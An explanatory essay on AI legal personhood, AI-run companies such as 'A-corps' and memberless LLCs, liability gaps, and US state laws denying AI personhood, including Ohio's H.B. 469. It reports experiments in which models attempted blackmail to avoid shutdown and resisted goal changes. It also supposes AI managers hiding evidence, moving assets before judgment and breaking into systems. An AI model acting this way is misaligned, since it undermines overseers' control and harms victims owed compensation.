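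The trade also has to be valuable enough. If it were worth only 0.5 to the AI system, peace would earn the system 3.5 and attacking would again earn it 4. Salib and Goldstein's argument therefore works only if people have something worth selling, even to a system that is better than they are at everything. They rely on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain if each specialises in what it does relatively well. A system whose time was extremely valuable might still pay people to do tasks it could do faster itself.

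They don't think these rights are a complete solution. For example, a contract in which both sides promised never to destroy each other would be worthless, because after a breach there might be nobody left to bring a lawsuit.

### Would an AI system care about losing money?

The invoicing company's agents are far from being a party to such a conflict. The "A-corp", or algorithmic corporation, proposed by Arbel and colleagues fits them better. Humans would own an A-corp and AI systems would run it. It would be a legal person with a secure digital certificate, and no contract or transfer of its assets would have legal effect without that certificate. Anyone who dealt with it could trace its actions to its human owners.

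Arbel and colleagues expect AI managers to avoid lawsuits, even if they aren't conscious and don't care about the law, because they need money and computing power to achieve almost any goal. The managers would also have a reason to check that the agents below them shared their goals, since a disloyal agent could waste the A-corp's assets or get it sued.

Some evidence suggests that AI systems respond to threats. Arbel and colleagues mention experiments in which models attempted blackmail to avoid shutdown, and Salib and Goldstein cite tests in which models resisted attempts to change their goals. But in those tests the model faced a direct threat to itself or its goals. An agent that sends a wrong payment may run for a few minutes, while a court might take three years to order compensation. By then the company would probably be using a different model. According to AI Frontiers, which is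 open to AI personhood, much more research is needed to determine whether legal incentives would influence an AI system's behaviour.

Even an AI manager that responded perfectly to the risk of losing money could be judgment-proof. Suppose it ran an A-corp that had $50,000 and whose agents could cause $10 million of harm. Like the invoicing company's founders, it would spend nothing on care until it had more than $1 million to lose, including expected future earnings.

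Arbel and colleagues also expect competition to eliminate badly run A-corps, which would lose their money and close. This may not work for rare accidents. For example, one A-corp with $1 million might spend nothing on care, while another with the same amount spends the efficient $230,259 a year. The careless A-corp has a 59% chance of avoiding an accident for five years, compared with 95% for the careful one. But by then the careless one would have saved about $1.15 million on care, more than it could lose in an accident. Competition could therefore favour the careless A-corp unless the law required A-corps to hold more capital or buy insurance.

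An A-corp with enough money would have one advantage over an ordinary subsidiary, provided its AI managers responded to incentives. The same $2 million would be at stake for both the founders, who own it, and the AI managers, who use it. Strangers would benefit most, because the AI managers could take precautions in thousands of small decisions that no human sees. The founders would also benefit, because they could supervise the agents less closely.

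However, a manager that wants to keep its money can also hide evidence or move the money before a court rules. An AI manager might do this faster than the people LoPucki describes shielding their assets. An agent can also break into a fitness company's booking system without a certificate, so an A-corp's paperwork would not necessarily reveal who was behind the worst conduct. Arbel and colleagues don't think voluntary adoption would be enough, and they discuss legal mandates.

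### Could AI control a company under existing law?

An AI system may not need new legislation to get much of what personhood offers. In 2014, the law professor Shawn Bayern described a way to do this with a limited liability company (LLC), a common form of US business whose owners are called members. A founder sets up an LLC as its only member and signs an agreement that the company will do whatever a particular piece of software decides. The founder puts money into the company and then resigns. The company now has no members, but it is still a legal person, and the software controls it.

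Under the model statute that many states follow, an LLC normally dissolves after 90 days without a member. Bayern argued that the founder's agreement could override that rule. If a state required a member, two LLCs could own each other.

LoPucki, who wrote *The Death of Liability*, took the idea further in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018). He argued that several kinds of company would work, and that governments would struggle to stop them because states and countries compete for company registration fees. He thought such companies would be especially useful to criminals because they could copy themselves and move abroad, and would have no human owner to punish.

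Others doubt that courts would accept this. The lawyer Matthew Scherer replied to Bayern in 2018 that the statutes, read as a whole, don't allow a company to operate indefinitely with nobody behind it. Corporations are a less promising route than LLCs, at least in Delaware, where directors must be natural persons, as Arbel and colleagues note. A human director could still approve whatever an AI system proposed, and outsiders might never notice.

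A company without people would also have trouble opening a US bank account, because banks have to identify their customers to prevent money laundering. Few honest founders would want such a company, because without members it has nobody to receive its profits. A founder who arranged to keep the profits, for example by charging the company rent for its software, would give victims somebody to pursue.

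Judgment-proof companies owned by people but run by AI systems are therefore a more likely problem than companies that nobody owns. If the invoicing company's founders let an AI system make every decision, they would still receive the profits and have limited liability. *From Slaves to Synths?* accepts that legislatures could create company structures for AI but argues that any limit on liability should be transparent and follow the rules that bind other companies.

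### US states that rule out AI personhood

Legislators in 12 US states have instead introduced bills since 2022 to deny AI systems legal personhood, declare that they aren't conscious, or both, according to AI Frontiers. Four of those states had enacted a ban by September 2026. The table shows the position in those four and in three others.

| State | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 |
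| North Dakota | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Law since 2024, with a court challenge pending in June 2026 |
| Tennessee | Law since April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | Passed the state House in March 2026, but not law by September |
| Kentucky | Proposed in September 2026 |
| Ohio | No hearing recorded between November 2025 and July 2026 |

The Idaho law was mostly about nature and animals, and AI was almost an afterthought. Newer measures focus on AI. Tennessee's law excludes AI, software and machines from the meaning of "person" throughout the state's code. It passed by votes of 26 to 6 and 93 to 2, according to FastDemocracy, which tracks legislation. Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) lists the appointment of AI-powered robots as chief executives among the reasons for the law.

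Some sponsors of bills to deny AI personhood have religious motives, but many also worry about accountability. Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, thinks AI should have no more rights "than a hammer would" and wants to stop companies from blaming it for accidents (SAN, *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*). *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that Representative Adrielle Camuel's proposal would also prevent people from using AI to avoid criminal liability.

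The four enacted laws change little for now, because AI systems didn't have legal personality before. They mainly stop judges from recognising it later. They also don't change the legal status of companies. Kalantry points out that Idaho and Utah expressly preserve the legal personality of corporations, and AI Frontiers notes that the laws don't settle whether a non-person may run a corporation. In Tennessee, the new definition might prevent an AI system from holding any company office that state law reserves for a "person".

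### Ohio's House Bill 469

Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced a bill in Ohio in September 2025 that covers both companies run by AI and companies with too little money. According to Ohio Capital Journal's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025), the bill is meant to rule out "it wasn't me, the AI did it" as a legal defence.

Under the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, any attempt to hold an AI system liable would be void. An AI system could not own property, including bank accounts and digital assets. Anything it earned would belong to the person responsible for its "development, deployment, or operation", although the bill has no rule for cases where a different company does each. An AI system also could not be an officer, director or manager of any company. The bill would therefore prevent AI systems from holding a fund for victims and from managing an A-corp,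 although an AI system could still make every decision if a human manager approved them all.

The bill would make the owner or user who "directed or employed" the AI responsible for harm, whether they used it properly or misused it. This looks like strict liability, but another clause provides that poor supervision "may constitute negligence", which would be unnecessary if owners always had to pay. Developers would be liable only for negligence or for defects in the system's design, construction or instructions. Strangers harmed by the invoicing company could sue it under this bill, but they would collect no more than $2 million unless they also had a claim against the developer.

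The clause of Ohio's H.B. 469 most relevant to judgment-proof operators would let victims make a parent company pay if they showed that an AI subsidiary was "intentionally undercapitalized to evade financial responsibility for damages". *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), the official summary for legislators, lists two other grounds: the use of a corporate structure to hide or deflect liability, and direct control over decisions about AI by a parent that is trying to shield itself behind layers of companies.

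This is better for victims than the usual law on piercing the veil, under which too little capital is rarely enough by itself. But victims would have to prove what the parent intended, and they could pierce the veil only on one of the bill's three grounds.

The clause's effect would depend on how often victims could prove intent. Suppose a parent with $10 million runs its agents through a subsidiary with $50,000. If victims succeeded half the time, the parent would have about $5 million at stake on average. It would spend about $161,000 on care, and the chance of an accident would be 2%. If victims succeeded one time in ten, the parent would spend about $4,400, and the chance of an accident would be 9.6%, almost as high as with no care.

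The bill doesn't require a minimum amount of capital or insurance, so courts would have no figure for judging whether a subsidiary had too little of either. A required amount would make a deliberate shortfall much easier to prove. The clause would do nothing about the two-founder company, which has no parent and isn't hiding anything.

The bill is unlikely to become law in its present form. It had three committee hearings in the autumn of 2025, and TechNet, a technology trade group, testified against it at the last one (Ohio House of Representatives, *House Bill 469*). Trau (2026) reported in November, in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*, that the state was unlikely to pass any AI regulation before the legislature's December deadline. Bills lapse if they haven't passed by the end of Ohio's two-year session, so Claggett would have to reintroduce this one.

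### Are the bans premature?

AI Frontiers argues that legislatures shouldn't rule out AI personhood before anyone knows whether it would be useful. Giving a very autonomous agent limited legal status might help when it is hard to show who was at fault for what the agent did. But it might also let a powerful AI system accumulate wealth and influence, which is one of the arguments for banning AI personhood. AI Frontiers prefers narrower prohibitions, such as a ban on AI voting, and small trials of different kinds of legal status.

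Tony Rost, who runs a non-profit called The Harder Problem, objects in The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* that none of the state laws expires or requires legislators to review it as the science develops. He accepts that companies shouldn't be able to shift liability onto their software, but suggests that a ban could lapse after ten years unless the legislature renewed it.

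Waiting to make AI systems legal persons does little to hinder efforts to solve the judgment-proof problem. No court had recognised an AI system as a person when Kalantry wrote, and a state can require operators to hold capital, insurance or a bond without deciding an AI system's legal status. The bans would do more harm if A-corps turned out to work, but a legislature could test that by exempting a company that has a human owner and requiring it to hold a large fund.

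States can also deal with blame-shifting, which worries many sponsors of personhood bans, without banning personhood. California has barred defendants in civil cases from arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. If the invoicing company's agents debited strangers' accounts there, the company couldn't escape liability by blaming the agents.
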